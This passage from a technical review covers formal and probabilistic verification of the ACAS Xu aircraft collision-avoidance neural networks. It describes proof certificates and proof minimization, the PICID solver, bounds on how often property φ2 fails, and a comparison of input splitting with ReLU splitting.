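The checker can also have faults. The original was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving facts about them. It uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that if it accepts the multipliers at a leaf, the constraints there have no solution. They proved only some of the corresponding facts about splits and lemmas. The replacement is more reliable than the original but slower.

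### Smaller proofs and a standard format

Marabou records a lemma whenever a ReLU rule tightens a bound, even if the proof never uses that bound. As a result, the average ACAS Xu certificate contained 302,021 lists of multipliers, one for each lemma or leaf. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) cut this number by more than 80 percent.

The method works backwards from each leaf. It finds the bounds that the contradiction uses and every lemma those bounds depend on, directly or through other lemmas, and deletes the rest. An optional step then looks for lemmas that a contradiction uses but would still hold without. For example, if the left side of the sum at a leaf is at most −2 with a certain lemma and at most −1 without it, it is negative either way, so that leaf doesn't need the lemma. In the small example above, the lemma has to stay, because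 without it the bound for the active case would rise from −0.5 to 0.5.

| | Original | Unused lemmas removed | Slack used as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of multipliers per proof | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 |
| Average solving time | 266 s | 300 s | 295 s |
| Average checking time | 66 s | 9 s | 8 s |
| Properties proved | 82 | 107 | 104 |
| Violations found | 41 | 44 | 44 |
| Out of memory | 57 | 0 | 11 |
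| Timed out | 0 | 29 | 21 |

The averages include only queries that every version solved, so they leave out the hardest ones. Better data structures account for part of the faster checking and alone cut the time from 66 to 47 seconds. The reduction in memory use is more important. With a 16 GB limit, the original version ran out of memory on nearly a third of the 180 queries, while the version that only removed unused lemmas never ran out and proved 25 more properties.

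The same tracing can speed up the search. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a solver for true-or-false logic. When Marabou rules out a combination of ReLU cases, the proof shows which of those cases caused the contradiction. CaDiCaL can then skip every other combination that contains them. PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for logic solvers, so that Carcara, an independent checker that uses exact arithmetic, can read them.

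The researchers compared PICID with Marabou and with NeuralSAT, a faster verifier that has its own proof format and checker. Each query had a limit of 90 minutes:

| | Marabou with Alethe | PICID | PICID on 16 cores | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 40 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| Properties proved | 82 | 95 | 110 | 135 |
| Proofs accepted | 82 | 94 | 98 | 58 |
| Proofs with a gap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
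| Checker out of time or memory | 0 | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| No proof produced | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 |

NeuralSAT's 135 proofs and 45 violations match the recorded results for φ1 to φ4. It is fast partly because it uses approximations that are hard to justify step by step, so checking its certificates takes more work. On the queries that all methods solved, NeuralSAT took 49 seconds on average to prove a property, and its checker took 731 seconds to check the proof. PICID took 128 seconds on 16 cores, and Carcara took 288 seconds to check its proof. NeuralSAT's checker also uses floating-point numbers, so its acceptance of a proof is weaker evidence than Carcara's.

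The proof with a gap is for a query that also caused numerical trouble in the earlier experiments. PICID tests its multipliers before recording them. If they fail, it marks the step as unproved, so the user can see where the answer might be wrong.

None of these experiments includes φ5 to φ10. A likely reason is that PICID can't yet handle disjunctions directly, although users can split a property that contains one into several queries, as the researchers did for an image benchmark. Carcara has therefore accepted a proof for 98 of the 139 pairs for which a property holds.

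### How often does φ2 fail?

φ2 fails on 39 of the 45 networks, but that number doesn't distinguish a network that goes wrong at a few isolated points from one that goes wrong in much of the region. One counterexample doesn't distinguish them either. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, instead treat the encounter as random, with a normal distribution for the inputs, and calculate limits on the probability that the network satisfies φ2.

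Their program divides the input space into boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls. CROWN, a method that computes linear bounds on a network's scores, then classifies each box as satisfying φ2 everywhere, violating it everywhere, or undecided. The probability that an encounter falls into a box is easy to calculate. If the inputs are independent, it is the product of five probabilities, one for each input range. Adding up the boxes gives

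P(satisfying boxes) ≤ P(φ2 is satisfied) ≤ 1 − P(violating boxes).

Large boxes that are entirely good or entirely bad are hard to find. The program samples inputs, keeps mainly those close to the boundary where φ2 starts to fail, and uses them to choose where to cut. It then continues with the undecided box that has the highest probability. The samples only guide the cuts and the verdicts come from CROWN, so the limits are guaranteed, unlike an estimate from random tests.

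For N(3,1), the satisfying boxes have a total probability of 92.3 percent and the violating ones 2.8 percent, leaving 4.9 percent undecided. The probability of a violation is therefore between 2.8 and 7.7 percent. The calculation took about three minutes, while a simpler method that always halves a box along its longest side didn't finish within two hours.

Li and colleagues ran an older tool, ProbStar, on the same nine networks. The table converts both sets of results into probabilities of a violation:

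| Network | Li and colleagues | ProbStar |
|---|---|---|
| N(1,6) | 0.0 to 1.5% | 0.3 to 6.6% |
| N(2,2) | 0.8 to 7.6% | 2.0 to 10.7% |
| N(2,9) | 0.0 to 4.6% | 0.0 to 12.0% |
| N(3,1) | 2.8 to 7.7% | 3.1 to 8.6% |
| N(3,6) | 1.8 to 8.5% | 2.1 to 12.0% |
| N(3,7) | 0.0 to 7.6% | 0.2 to 8.8% |
| N(4,1) | 0.0 to 3.8% | 0.1 to 8.5% |
| N(4,7) | 2.1 to 8.7% | 2.1 to 12.1% |
| N(5,3) | 0.0 to 2.7% | 0.0 to 4.6% |

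All nine networks violate φ2, but at different rates. The range for N(3,1) lies entirely above the range for N(5,3), where ReluVal had difficulty finding a violation. On every network, the new method gives a tighter upper limit than ProbStar, and ProbStar's lower limit is at least as tight as the new method's. If both tools used the same distribution, their limits can be combined, which narrows the range for N(3,1) to between 3.1 and 7.7 percent.

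These percentages depend on the assumed distribution. Li and colleagues don't report its mean or spread, and nothing suggests it reflects real air traffic. The figures are useful for comparing networks, but they don't predict how often an aircraft would get bad advice.

The paper also misstates φ2 as forbidding COC from having the lowest score, which is the condition of φ3 and φ4. The results suggest that the program used the correct condition. Under the printed one, N(1,6) would advise COC in at most 1.5 percent of encounters with a distant intruder, even though the previous advisory was COC. Such a low rate is hard to believe, whereas rare violations of the real φ2 are plausible.

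Li and colleagues also tested nine networks trained to imitate these, using the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU. The copy of N(3,1) violates φ2 with a probability of at most 1.4 percent, about half the lower limit for the original. A copy can therefore violate a property at a different rate from the original, whether it imitates a network or the table.

### Splitting inputs or ReLUs

When a verifier can't decide a property at once, it splits the problem, either by dividing an input range or by treating a ReLU's two cases separately. Comparing different tools doesn't show which technique is better, because the tools differ in many other ways. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) compares both techniques within one program, using benchmarks from the 2024 competition and the same method for bounding the scores.

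| | ACAS Xu | LinearizeNN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs per network | 5 | 4 | 3,072 |
| Properties tested | 186 | 60 | 100 |
| Undecided without splitting | 131 | 50 | 80 |
| Undecided after splitting inputs | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Undecided after splitting ReLUs | 61 | 41 | 56 |

On ACAS Xu, input splitting proved 138 properties and found all 47 violations. ReLU splitting proved 83, found 42, and took almost four times as long in total. But on CIFAR-100, a set of small color photographs, ReLU splitting raised the number of proofs from 8 to 32, while input splitting added none.

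This is mostly because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With five inputs, a verifier can cut every range several times, and in the small boxes that result, far fewer ReLUs can still be either active or inactive. With 3,072 inputs, it can't cut every range even once, and cutting the range of a single color value hardly affects the result. Splitting a ReLU is more effective there because the sum that enters it depends on many inputs.

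The number of undecided ReLUs also matters. Lemesle and colleagues also tested a network that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms, with seven inputs and only 75 hidden units. Both techniques proved all four of its properties, but ReLU splitting was faster, taking 95 seconds compared with 140.

PyRAT itself may also partly explain the ACAS Xu result. Bunel and colleagues had found little difference between input splitting and ReLU splitting on these networks, and Lemesle and colleagues acknowledge that PyRAT's way of choosing which ReLU to split needs improvement. NeuralSAT, which organizes its search around ReLU cases, solved all 180 queries in the PICID tests, though it had 90 minutes for each, compared with PyRAT's 116 seconds. The PyRAT comparison shows that input splitting works very well with five inputs, but not that ReLU splitting must do badly.

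Success on ACAS Xu is therefore a poor predictor of success on images. PyRAT came second in the 2024 competition, but it had about 500 more timeouts than the winner, α,β-CROWN. Lemesle and colleagues attribute the gap to benchmarks with many inputs, such as CIFAR-100. A developer who tuned a verifier only on the ten properties could easily choose a technique that fails on networks with more inputs.

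### Comparing a network with the whole table

The ten properties cover selected regions, but the score table specifies the right advice everywhere. Lemesle and colleagues describe a requirement, taken from earlier work by Damour and colleagues, that uses all of it. For any box of inputs X, the network may give only advice that the table also gives somewhere in that box:

N(X) ⊆ LUT(X),

where LUT stands for the lookup table. If the table advises COC or weak left within a box, for example, a strong right from the network at any point in the box breaks the requirement. Nobody has to guess which behavior matters, as the Stanford team did when it wrote φ2.

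A project with Airbus used this approach to check ACAS Xu networks with PyRAT. Airbus then built a hybrid system that relies on a network only where PyRAT has verified it. The project's networks store their weights as 8-bit integers to save memory, so the results don't apply to the 45 Reluplex networks.
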